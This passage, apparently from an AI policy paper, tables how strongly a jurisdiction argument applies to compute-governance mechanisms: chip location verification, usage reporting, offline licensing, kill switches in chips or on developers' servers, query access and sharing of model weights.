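The table applies the five premises of the jurisdiction argument to each mechanism. Kill switches have two rows because a switch inside a chip gives whoever controls it power over other people's property, while a developer can already stop a model on its own servers. No accepted body ranks governments for any of these purposes, so the marks in that column show how much the lack of such a body matters. The argument is strongest against detailed usage reporting and kill switches in chips, and weakest against query access and kill switches for a developer's own servers.

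| Mechanism | The company loses the answer "we cannot" | Many governments can compel the holder | No accepted body ranks governments | Thieves could use it | Lawmakers should answer for misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Weakly: Nvidia can already locate many chips | Strongly: chip makers hold records and sell in many countries | Weakly: a check that shows only the country requires little trust | Strongly: intruders have stolen similar records | Weakly: rough locations do limited harm |
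| Usage reporting | Strongly: chip makers can't now see most customers' work | Strongly: police can demand reports wherever the company operates | Strongly: governments disagree about which uses are crimes | Strongly: detailed reports would identify customers | Strongly: use against dissidents is foreseeable |
| Offline licensing | Strongly: makers can't now stop most chips they have sold | Weakly: other governments can't legally compel a regulator that signs licences | Strongly: governments haven't agreed who should sign | Weakly: a thief could license smuggled chips but not stop licensed ones | Strongly: an issuer could foreseeably use refusals as pressure |
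| Kill switch in chips | Strongly: it adds a power over chips already sold | Strongly: a maker that holds the key has large markets to protect | Strongly: even allies may distrust the government that required it | Strongly: one stolen key could stop many chips | Strongly: a shutdown could endanger people abroad |
| Kill switch for a developer's own servers | Not at all: the developer can already stop the model | Weakly: developers can avoid some countries, as OpenAI and Anthropic avoid mainland China | Weakly: a government can limit its order to its own market | Weakly: the developer could restore the service | Weakly: the law adds little to an existing ability |
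| Query access | Not at all: developers already answer customers' queries | Weakly: developers can avoid some countries | Weakly: developers already choose which countries to serve | Weakly: the developer can close a stolen account | Weakly: most misuse is already open to paying customers |
| Weight access | Weakly: developers already have the weights, but a law creates a routine for sharing them | Weakly: developers can avoid some countries | Strongly: nobody decides which governments may safely hold a copy | Strongly: every official copy is another target | Strongly: nobody can recall a copy after misuse |
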